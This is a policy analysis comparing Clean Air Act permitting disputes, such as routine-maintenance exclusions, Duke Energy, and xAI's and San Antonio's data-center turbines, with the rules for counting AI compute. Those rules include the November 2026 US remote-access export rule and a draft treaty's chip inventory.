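1. Check whether the plant is a major source. In areas with clean air, this generally means that it could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in some industries.
2. Decide whether the work is a physical change or a change in how the plant operates. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement are excluded, and so is simply running the plant for longer.
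3. Compare the plant's actual emissions, averaged over two earlier years, with those expected after the work. For nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, an increase of 40 tons a year is significant.
4. If the increase is significant, add the plant's other increases and subtract its reductions over roughly the five years before construction. The owner needs a permit only if the net increase is also significant.

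Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and a boiler overhaul would raise that to 1,060. In the past five years, another project added 30 tons and closing an old unit removed 70. The net increase is 60 + 30 − 70 = 20 tons, so the overhaul needs no review. Without the closure, the increase would be 90 tons and the owner would need a permit.

An owner calculates the five-year sum only if the latest project is significant by itself, so the sum misses a series of small projects. If an owner makes three changes in three years and each adds 35 tons, the review of each change ends at the third step and nobody adds up the 105 tons. In this respect the test is weaker than a look-back test that sums every addition.

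The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with this by counting projects together if they are substantially related, technically or economically, under a policy it adopted in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2018. The agency presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate, though evidence can show otherwise. The owner should have counted the three 35-ton changes as 105 tons if they were stages of one boiler overhaul, but could count them separately, even if they happened in the same year, if they were unrelated repairs in different parts of the plant.

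A regulator must also decide which equipment belongs to the same plant. Federal rules generally treat equipment as one plant if it is in the same industrial category, on adjoining land and under common control. All three conditions must hold, so an owner can argue that two neighboring facilities are separate because different companies run them or because they are in different industries.

### What counts as routine

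Wisconsin Electric Power Company had a coal plant at Port Washington, on Lake Michigan, with five 80-megawatt units built between 1935 and 1950. By the 1980s, the plant's steel steam drums were cracking, and the company had shut down one unit in case its drum burst. It proposed to replace the drums on four units and the air heaters on four, taking each unit out of service for nine months. The work would cost at least $70.5 million and let the plant run until 2010, instead of retiring in stages in 1992 and 1999.

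The company argued that replacing worn parts with similar ones changed nothing, because it only let the plant operate as it had before. But Clay (1988), an EPA official, concluded in *Applicability of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and New Source Performance Standards* that the renovation was a physical change and that the routine exclusion didn't cover it. The agency made such decisions case by case, based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work.

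A federal appeals court upheld that conclusion in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly*. Judge Cudahy (1990) pointed out that the company's own statements weakened its case. In its application to the state utility regulator, it called the project a "life extension" and said that the application excluded repetitive maintenance. It also said that the work would normally occur only once or twice in a unit's life. The company listed forty air heaters that other plants had replaced without a review, but most had a different design, and at least one type let workers replace the worn surfaces without removing the whole heater. Cudahy warned that the company's reading would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" for old plants, because owners could keep rebuilding them.

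The case also dealt with equipment that was idle or running below full capacity. Under a related program, which limits emissions per hour, the EPA compared what each unit could emit just before the renovation with what it could emit afterwards. The company ran ten-hour tests that showed two of the worn units could still reach their design capacity. The EPA accepted that their hourly emissions wouldn't rise and exempted both from the hourly standards. It gave a baseline of zero to the unit that the company had shut down. The company argued that it had chosen to shut the unit down for safety, so the shutdown didn't show what the unit could do, but the court let the baseline stand.

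For the yearly test, the EPA used 1983 and 1984 as its baseline, before the discovery of the cracks cut production. It then assumed that the renovated plant would run at full capacity. The court rejected this assumption, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). Comparing past use with future capacity makes almost any project appear to increase emissions, since few plants run at full capacity all year.

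In 1999, the EPA began a much larger enforcement campaign against owners of old coal plants who it believed had made major modifications without permits. Courts disagreed about what made work routine. In 2003, a federal court in Ohio asked mainly whether the work was routine for the individual generating unit and ruled against Ohio Edison, which had replaced major components to reduce breakdowns. That same year, a North Carolina court hearing the EPA's case against Duke Energy looked at what was routine in the industry. That reading favors owners, because a project done only once in each boiler's life can still be common across the industry.

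### The 20 percent exemption

Also in 2003, the EPA tried to replace its case-by-case judgment with a fixed rule. The rule would have let owners install identical or functionally equivalent parts without a review if the parts cost no more than 20% of the value of replacing the whole process unit, such as a boiler with its turbine and generator. The work could have raised emissions, but not above an enforceable limit, and it couldn't have changed the unit's basic design.

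For a unit that would cost $500 million to replace, the exemption would have covered a $100 million project, which is more than the stated minimum cost of the whole Port Washington renovation. It would have given owners certainty and spared the EPA from arguing about purpose and frequency. But a project's cost is a poor guide to how much more a plant will pollute. Replacing a cheap part that had been limiting output could increase emissions substantially, while an expensive replacement might not increase them at all.

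New York and other states challenged the rule. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it before it took effect and struck it down in March 2006. Congress had defined a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions, and Judge Judith Rogers wrote for the court that the EPA couldn't read "any" as "some". The court did not rule out exemptions for trivial increases in pollution, and the older case-by-case exclusion stayed in force.

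The decision rested on the word "any" in one statute, so Congress could still write a percentage exemption into a law on computing. The Senate's moratorium bill uses "upgrading" without "any" in front of it, which gives an agency more freedom to exclude small upgrades and owners more room to argue about which upgrades are small.

### Duke Energy and the choice of unit

Duke's case reached the Supreme Court on a different point. According to the Federalist Society's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp* page, Duke carried out 29 extensive projects at its plants between 1988 and 2000, all without permits under the program for areas with clean air. The projects let the plants run for more hours, so their yearly emissions rose. Duke argued that the projects were not modifications because hourly emissions were unchanged.

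For example, a boiler that emits 500 kilograms of a pollutant an hour and runs for 6,000 hours a year emits 3,000 metric tons a year. If new parts let it run for 7,500 hours, its yearly emissions rise by a quarter, to 3,750 tons, although its hourly rate stays the same.

The EPA used hourly emissions to decide what counted as a "modification" in one program and yearly emissions in another. A lower court had held that it must define the term the same way in both. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in 2007 in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp*, so the yearly test applied to Duke's projects. The ruling didn't establish that all 29 projects needed permits, because the courts still had to consider Duke's other defenses. In a law review article, Rabinowitsh described the ruling as closing part of a loophole and expected it to affect many of the other cases from the 1999 campaign.

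Running a plant for longer doesn't by itself trigger a review. In Duke's case, the EPA objected to longer hours that resulted from physical work. The Justice Department's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp* reply brief listed restoring a "temporarily disabled unit to service" among the changes that needed no permit. Whether restarting a unit needed a permit therefore depended largely on what counted as temporary and how much the owner had to rebuild first.

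### Relabelling, delay and avoidance

The court records show that owners did major work without permits and later defended it as routine, or as no modification at all. It is harder to show that they knew the description was wrong. The Wisconsin company openly called its project a life extension and submitted it to regulators before starting. Duke relied on a reading of the regulations that one appeals court accepted. The EPA chose which plants to sue, so the lawsuits can't show how common relabelling was.

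Economists studying New Source Review have mostly measured how owners changed their investment, closures and emissions, rather than how they labeled their projects. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) used records of manufacturing plants in New York State from 1980 to 1990, when the review was stricter in counties with polluted air. It found that the review led owners to modify existing plants less often and did little to hasten the closure of dirty ones. Those owners avoided the review by leaving their plants unchanged, so they did not need to mislabel anything.

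*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2009) studied the campaign that began in 1999, in which the EPA sued the owners of 46 plants. Plants with high past emissions and large past investments were estimated to be the most likely targets. Shortly before the suits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose estimated probability of being sued was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that owners tried to make their plants less attractive targets. The link between investment and lawsuits fits the EPA's claim that owners had avoided the review for large projects, but it could equally mean that the EPA targeted the plants where the most money had been spent.

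Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, examined spending at coal plants as enforcement increased. They found some evidence that capital spending fell at the plants most at risk of losing their exemption, and no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. This is indirect evidence about relabelling. If owners had continued the same projects but moved the cost from the capital budget to the maintenance budget, maintenance spending should have risen as capital spending fell. The study found no sign of such a rise, although it could have missed a small one. The results are more consistent with owners putting off work.

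*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2011) instead modeled when owners of fossil-fuel boilers would keep or retire them. Such a model can estimate how much an exemption for existing equipment encourages owners to keep it. But it can't distinguish an owner who makes honest repairs to an old boiler from one who rebuilds it and calls the work maintenance, since both keep the boiler.

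The studies give better evidence for delay and avoidance than for false labels, partly because delay is easier to detect. Researchers can find missing investment by comparing plants, but to count mislabeled projects they would need the work orders and an independent judgment of each project.

### xAI's trailer-mounted turbines

The same law is back in court, this time over the gas turbines that power data centers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, runs a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, for its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026. According to its *Complaint* (2026), xAI and a subsidiary had three turbines there in August 2025 and planned to have 16. The plan grew to 17 and then 18 by September 10, and in December they added nine more, for a total of 27 turbines with at least 495 megawatts of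 capacity.

The number kept rising after the lawsuit began. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put it at 57 in June, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) put it at 69 in October.

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 63 tons each on average. Four average turbines would exceed the 250-ton limit for a major source, although the turbines differ in size and only some have catalytic controls. Adding turbines a few at a time wouldn't have kept the plant below the limit for long. xAI instead described the turbines as temporary and mobile, and relied on an exemption that had no size limit.

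xAI's turbines sit on flatbed trailers, and the company expected each to stay for less than twelve months. In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it needed no air permit for them. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) argues for the company's position, describing the turbines as modular units that provide power only until the site has a grid connection. One practical reason for such an exemption is that a permit process designed for permanent power stations could be excessive for a generator that leaves after a few weeks.

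The NAACP responds that the turbines operate as a power station. They stand on concrete pads, with gas lines, water pipes, transformers and exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building. Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* reports that each turbine weighs over 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources, which under federal law are mainly vehicles and machines that pollute as they move. The state lists fifteen kinds of equipment that need no construction permit, but it has no category for temporary equipment. Under federal standards, a turbine mounted on a vehicle for portability can still be stationary. The EPA repeated this in January 2026, three months before the lawsuit.

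In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, citing the military's use of xAI's models. It also argued that permitting was a matter for Mississippi, which had "decided no permit was required", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Judge Debra Brown let the department join on October 19 but refused to dismiss the suit. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion, despite the state agency's letter. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

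Brown's ruling removes xAI's main argument for operating without permits, but she hasn't yet decided whether the company broke the law or what it would have to do if it did. At the end of October, she still had to rule on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines during the case. A month later, the federal government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the suit (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). If xAI loses, federal rules allow penalties of up to $124,426 per day of violation.

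Mississippi also extended the "temporary" period for some of the turbines from twelve months to seventeen, because their permanent, permitted replacements were late. In August, the company announced that it would remove the unpermitted turbines and build a larger, permitted plant, which is expected to take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. At xAI's first Memphis site, the company similarly ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. By then, the data center had been running on the turbines for months.

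### Separate permits in San Antonio

The dispute in San Antonio, Texas, is about how to group equipment. Vantage Data Centers is developing two campuses on the west side of the city, and VoltaGrid supplies their power. The sites have 151 backup diesel generators and two gas power plants with 423 megawatts of capacity, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten Clean Air Act lawsuit over San Antonio data centers* (2026). In 2024 and 2025, the companies obtained four state authorizations, each for a minor source of pollution.

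Three environmental groups objected that the equipment at the campuses was interconnected and should have been reviewed as major sources. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen said in Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026) that a single application covering Vantage's data centers and VoltaGrid's power plants would have required a major permit. Such a permit generally requires pollution controls, monitoring and a chance for the public to comment before construction.

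The groups estimate that the facilities could emit about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This is a legal measure of potential emissions, not a forecast. It assumes that equipment runs at full capacity all year unless an enforceable limit prevents that. Backup diesels normally run only for tests and power cuts, so the total could change greatly depending on how many hours a court attributes to them. The area's ozone levels already exceed the federal standard, so the threshold for a major source is much lower than the 250 tons that applies in Southaven.

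Vantage responded that it worked closely with regulators throughout and is committed to complying with the law. The companies could also argue that a data center and a power plant belong to different industries, or that Vantage and VoltaGrid don't control each other. The groups can reply that each gas plant exists to serve the campus beside it. Mondaq expects challenges to be most likely where a power plant and a data center share a location, were developed together or depend on each other economically.

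Public Citizen and the Sierra Club sued in September (Beck, 2026, *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*). In early November, they asked the court to pause construction of the power plants and generators (Monterose, 2026, *Nonprofits Seek To Halt Texas Data Center Support Projects*). Two weeks later, the companies responded that private groups can't constitutionally enforce the Clean Air Act in this way (Mehta, 2026, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*). Brown had rejected a similar argument in Mississippi, but her decision doesn't bind the Texas court. No ruling has been reported yet on whether the equipment should be counted together.

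Other Texas data centers have split their permits over time. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) found that dozens had obtained minor permits and several later applied for much larger expansions. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, the developers built 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, and now want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that all of it should have been in one permit. The expansion still needs approval, but officials will find it harder to refuse now that the data center is already there.

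### From emissions to computing capacity

Duke's argument has a close counterpart in computing, where a cluster's FLOP/s resembles an hourly emission rate and the FLOP it performs in a year resembles a yearly emission total. When the company with 30,000 H100s switches on its 10,000 idle chips, its rated speed stays the same, but the number of calculations its running chips can do in a year rises by half. A rule based on rated speed would treat the idle chips as existing capacity, as the EPA did with the two worn units that could still reach their design output, while a rule based on yearly use would count the change as an increase.

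The Port Washington plant also suggests a way to classify idle chips. The two units that passed the tests counted at full capacity, and the one that couldn't run safely counted as zero. By the same reasoning, chips that an owner could start immediately would belong in the baseline, while chips waiting for a new transformer would not. An owner who installed the transformer and called it maintenance would be adding 10,000 chips to the site's usable capacity. This distinction is fairly easy to check by switching the chips on.

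The test for routine work carries over less well to AI chips. Replacing a steam drum was rare, which helped the EPA show that it wasn't routine. AI companies replace chips every few years, so an owner could truthfully describe even a complete replacement as normal for the industry. The swap of 80,000 H100s for 717 GB300 racks, which raised a site's TPP by 144% without using more power, would cost about $2.9 billion at $4 million a rack. The frequency of such swaps would support calling it routine, but its cost and extent would count against that. A regulator using the EPA's five factors would have to decide which mattered most, and owners wouldn't know the answer in advance.

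A fixed exemption for partial replacements would be clearer but easier to exploit. If owners could replace a fifth of their chips, measured by power, at a time without review, each round in this example would add about 366 million TPP. The first round would raise the site's total by 29%, and after five rounds the owner would have replaced everything. Another EPA rule would partly address this. It treats a plant as new, regardless of its emissions, once the replaced parts cost more than half as much as a comparable new plant. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data center, so a complete replacement would probably exceed that limit even if power use didn't change.

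The two fields differ most in measurement. Coal plants have had continuous monitors in their stacks since the 1990s, so a regulator can compare an owner's forecast with the plant's later emissions. The nearest equivalent in a data center is the electricity meter. It would show idle chips being turned on, since 10,000 H100s need about 14.5 megawatts with cooling, but it would not reveal the replacement of old chips with faster ones. A count of operations would be a closer equivalent. Chips and the software that manages them can record how heavily the chips are used, but the owner controls those records, and no outside instrument can measure calculations as a stack monitor measures emissions.

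A stack monitor measures the pollution that the law is trying to reduce, but a computing threshold only roughly indicates what an owner could do. A ton of nitrogen oxides has much the same effect whoever emits it, while the same chips can run a customer helpline or train a dangerous model. Better metering would therefore help a regulator detect an increase in capacity, but it would not show how much the increase mattered.

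The owner of a computing cluster also has less reason to risk a false description, because reporting costs far less than complying with New Source Review, which can require expensive equipment and delays construction while the owner waits for a permit. Air permits are a better guide to how owners would behave under a moratorium or a licensing rule, where whether a project goes ahead could depend on its label. Even then, owners of AI chips may be less willing to wait than the factory owners in New York State were, because chips lose their value much faster than boilers do.

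Outsiders can also see more of a power plant than of the computing hardware in a data center. The NAACP used aerial photographs to count 18 turbines at Southaven on October 31, 2025, and thermal images from the same day to show that at least nine were running. It also had the company's emails to the state agency. A thermal camera above a data center might show that the cooling system was working harder, but not whether the building held 20,000 chips or 30,000.

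## The November 2026 US export rule and capacity already installed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license when advanced chips go to a foreign data center that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule depends less on how many chips a building holds than on who can use them, so it can also apply to chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

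The rule covers licensing for overseas capacity and doesn't impose a general duty to report computing clusters. National Law Review notes that it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. An owner of 100,000 H100s in Texas therefore needs no license under it, nor does an owner of the same number in France, as long as no restricted company uses them.

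### What needs a license

The bureau wrote the rule because Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best US chips could apparently still rent them. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The bureau had also advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

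The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license to export advanced chips, ship them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the data center "is providing or will provide" access above the threshold to restricted companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

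The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, if a Singapore company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the rule treats the computing power as provided "for" the Chinese company. The rule still covers the chips if they are built into a foreign-made server.

### Chips that change use without moving

The bureau's rule can cover chips that stay where they are, which a rule triggered by shipments would normally miss. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", in wording that WilmerHale quotes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this binds whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule still needs an event to trigger it, but that event can happen inside a data center that has received no deliveries.

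Suppose a hall in Thailand holds 1,000 H100s that have been idle since 2025. They add nothing to the total while they sit idle, or if the owner switches them on for a Thai university. If the owner instead rents them all to a Chinese AI developer, the owner needs a license first, because the developer would get 15.8 million TPP. This requirement doesn't depend on whether the owner calls the change an activation, an upgrade or a new service contract.

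The rule does exclude computing power for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to choose which products to show. A Chinese retailer could use 5,000 H100s for this without a license, provided the supplier reported the arrangement to the bureau. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and the exclusion doesn't cover software that generates new content. If the retailer began using the same chips to write product descriptions, the exclusion would no longer apply.

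Suppliers that ship chips without a license must also tell recipients that using the chips for restricted customers later would need the bureau's authorization, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). This duty covers shipments from November 19 onward, so owners of chips shipped earlier may never have received such a warning.

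### A "service upgrade" from 600 chips to 900

Suppose a data center outside the United States has 2,000 H100-equivalents and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. In December 2026, without buying or moving any chips, it raises the company's share to 900 and records the change as a service upgrade.

| Chips available to the customer | Total TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 9,504,000 | No |
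| 757 | 11,990,880 | No |
| 758 | 12,006,720 | Yes |
| 900 | 14,256,000 | Yes |

The data center crosses the threshold at the customer's 758th chip, the 158th of the 300 it adds, and needs a license before providing that chip. Adding the chips in batches of 50 wouldn't avoid the requirement, because the threshold applies to the customer's whole allocation, not to each addition. The fourth batch would bring the total to 800 chips and require a license.

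A genuine hardware upgrade would have the same result. Suppose the customer keeps 600 chips, but the data center replaces its H100s one at a time with Nvidia's B200s, which National Law Review rates at 36,000 TPP each. The customer's total passes 12 million at the 124th replacement and reaches 21.6 million after all 600.

Crossing the threshold also affects the rest of the data center. The rule covers chips going to a data center that "is providing" access above the threshold, and it isn't limited to chips the restricted customer will use. On a literal reading, a supplier would then need a license even to deliver replacement chips for the other 1,100.

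A separate test depends on the customer's share of the data center's computing power. The bureau says the 2023 control already covered exports for a restricted company that was the main remote user, with more than 50% of that power. With 900 of the 2,000 chips, the customer has 45% and doesn't meet this test, but it would with 1,001.

### Arrangements that began before the rule

The rule does not exempt existing customers. An operator whose data center was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at February 17, 2027, and note that filing an application by then isn't enough. The bureau decides applications case by case, so an operator that applies on time could still miss the deadline if the decision is late.

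This replaced a more lenient position. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau had told legitimate data center operators earlier in the year that its guidance didn't require them to stop using their chips "until further notice".

The rule doesn't define "significant volume." If it means less than 12 million TPP, the data center that rented out 600 chips before November 19 might need a license to continue. The better reading is that it means the same 12 million. WilmerHale thinks the bureau had that figure in mind, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) applies the 90-day deadline only above it. A lower limit would also be odd, because a data center could start a 600-chip arrangement today without a license but would need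 one to continue an identical arrangement from last year.

It is harder to say what an operator would violate by missing the deadline. The main prohibition covers only shipments and changes of use. If a Chinese company has rented the same 900 chips since 2025 for the same purpose, neither has happened since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. The stated consequence is that the data center would "face future export restrictions". That would be a serious threat to an operator planning to buy new chips in 2027, but less so to one planning to run its old chips until they wear out.

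Some existing arrangements may already have violated the 2023 control. The bureau says that suppliers who sent chips to a data center mainly for a Chinese remote user needed a license all along, and that companies in violation should disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could reasonably object that the bureau had told it the opposite. The bureau could reply that the advice concerned the sale of computing services, while the 2023 control concerned exports of the chips used to provide them.

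According to a Greenberg Traurig advisory published by Mondaq (2026), the maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and individuals in criminal cases face up to 20 years in prison. The advisory adds that companies that only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed export controls didn't apply to them.

### When a data center won't identify its customers

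A supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center won't or can't answer, the supplier is presumed to have "knowledge" of a prohibited use and needs a license unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. According to National Law Review, the bureau added the ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

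The presumption applies to suppliers, so it affects installed chips only indirectly. If the data center with 2,000 chips never orders another, no supplier has a reason to ask about the customer with 900. Once it orders a new server, the supplier has to ask about the data center's customers in general, not just those who will use that server. The answer could reveal that the "service upgrade" took the data center over the threshold. But the presumption applies when information is missing, not when it is false, and a supplier cannot independently count the chips available to each customer.

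### Counting shipments and counting access

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule repealed, measured capacity differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025 and announced that May that it wouldn't enforce it. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with an exception for small orders that let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year. According to JD Supra, recipients had to provide a certification and tell the bureau when they reached the annual maximum, and shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice.

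The allowance counted chips as they arrived, while the new threshold counts the chips that restricted companies can use, regardless of when the chips arrived. The table applies both methods to the same events.

| Event | Counted as shipments per year | Counted as access by restricted companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 H100s arrive in December and 1,600 more in January, all for unrestricted customers | 25.3 million TPP in each year, within the allowance | None |
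| A Chinese customer's share of installed chips rises from 600 to 900 | None | Rises from 9.5 to 14.3 million TPP, over the threshold |
| 700 new H100s replace 700 that a Chinese customer was using | 11.1 million TPP | 11.1 million TPP before and after |

In the first case, the buyer receives 3,200 chips in two months without exceeding the allowance, because the count restarts on January 1. It could also receive 1,600 chips every year and build up a large cluster. An annual count of shipments is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity a buyer has. It also misses changes in how the buyer uses chips it already has, and it counts replacements as growth.

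Counting access, by contrast, can miss chips that have already been delivered. If a company stored 50,000 H100s in Indonesia, they wouldn't add to the total under section 744.24 until a restricted company could use them or was going to. A shipment count would at least record their arrival.

WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low because the old allowance was more than twice as high. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the allowance limited a year's deliveries to one customer, while the threshold limits how much computing capacity restricted companies can use at any time. A data center in Europe could buy far more than 12 million TPP for its ordinary customers without needing a license under the new data center control.

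The November rule still uses shipment records, but only for chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These chips need a separate license, whatever their use. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send the bureau monthly reports that include the product, its TPP and the quantity. The reports will show how much capacity those companies add from now on, but not how much they already had. Malaysia's planned disclosure law might not fill that gap, because it may cover only new imports.

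### What the bureau hasn't settled

The rule leaves unclear whether an operator must combine the computing power it provides to unrelated restricted customers. If the data center kept its first Chinese customer at 600 chips and rented the other 300 to a different Chinese company, the answer would determine whether it crosses the threshold. The preamble supports either reading, because it refers to computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country in one sentence and for "companies" in the next. Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the threshold, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a measure that covers their entire customer base.

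Both approaches are defensible. Two competitors with 450 chips each can't easily train a model together, so adding up their chips could overstate the danger. But the bureau wants to limit the computing power that restricted companies obtain abroad, and counting each company separately would not limit their combined access. Until the bureau clarifies the point, the cautious approach is to add up the chips.

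Chips available for only part of the day are also difficult to count. Suppose the customer has 600 chips around the clock and may use another 300 for twelve hours each night. The daily average is 750 chips, or 11.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the nighttime total of 900 chips is above it. The rule defines "aggregate TPP" as the sum of the chips' TPP values and doesn't mention hours, which favors counting all 900. It also refers to access, so the extra 300 probably count even on nights when the customer doesn't use them.

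Whether an operator crosses the threshold can depend on how its chips are rated. The National Law Review estimates 54,000 TPP for each GPU in a GB300 rack. At that rating, three racks total 11.7 million TPP, and an operator needs a fourth to cross the threshold. Nvidia's own 4-bit rating implies 60,000 TPP per GPU, which brings three racks to almost 13 million. An operator that relied on the lower estimate could exceed the threshold with three racks without realizing it.

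Indirect access is even harder to measure. Suppose a Singapore developer rents 2,000 H100s to run its model, and Chinese companies account for a tenth of the use. Counting only their share gives 200 chips, well below the threshold, while counting all the rented chips gives 2,000. The reference to "providing" models to restricted companies shows that this kind of access can count, but it doesn't specify how much of the capacity to include.

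Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise with the bureau. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and the rule applies in the meantime.

### The government's aim and the objections

The bureau describes the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls on chip exports. The preamble gives weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of what advanced models could support. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that China's government called the move contrary to a consensus between the two countries' leaders.

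Law firms that advise chip companies and data centers have raised most of the industry's objections. One practical objection is that an operator may need to know who its customers' customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information. The 90-day deadline leaves little time to renegotiate those contracts. Large cloud companies can probably build systems to track this, but a small data center that rents whole racks to a reseller may not know who uses them.

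A more fundamental objection is that the bureau may lack the authority to regulate remote access. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access through cloud services, and that Congress hasn't passed the bill. Critics can argue that the bureau wouldn't have needed the bill if it already had that power. The bureau can answer that it is regulating the use of exported chips, which its transfer rules already covered, rather than computing services as such.

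Whether a court treats renting out computing power as a transfer matters most for installed capacity. Shipping new chips is plainly an export, so the bureau could require a license for it under either ruling. When an operator raises a customer's share of installed chips from 600 to 900, the only "transfer" is the change of use. If a court held that renting isn't a transfer, the operator could make that change without a license.

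## Rules and checks that would catch reclassified capacity

The November export rule can apply to chips that never move, but only when their users come from restricted countries. A general reporting rule would need another way to cover idle, surplus or split capacity. The most thorough option is a full inventory, in which owners report all the computing capacity they have rather than their recent actions.

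MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the strictest version of these rules. It covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and would give each country 120 days to find them all and bring them into facilities declared to an international body. Governments would register the location, type, quantity and network connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

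If a national law copied this duty but kept a threshold of 25,000 H100-equivalents, the company with 20,000 running chips and 10,000 idle ones would have to list all 30,000 in its first return. Switching on the idle racks later wouldn't change the register, so the company would gain nothing by calling the work an upgrade. The register also wouldn't show that the racks were now running. The draft treaty covers that separately by having inspectors monitor how chips are used or confirm that they are off.

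The treaty would also count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the international body certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't reduce a cluster's reported capacity by writing off some of its chips. In the earlier example, the owner replaces 80,000 H100s with GB300 racks that provide 3,100 million TPP. Even if the owner called this a replacement, the removed H100s would add another 1,270 million TPP until the owner sold them or had them destroyed under supervision.

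This overstates capacity because some of the chips really are broken, but the error should be small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 80,000 chips would lose about 360 a year.

Governments would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, even within one country, and wait for approval. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty similarly exchanged lists of their large warships and notified each other when they replaced one. The transfer rule wouldn't cover a new cable between two clusters, which would appear only in the next update of the register, up to 90 days later. In that time, a newly joined cluster of 120,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations,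 exceeding the 10^26 threshold for a model. A national law could close this gap by requiring notice of new connections as well as new chips.

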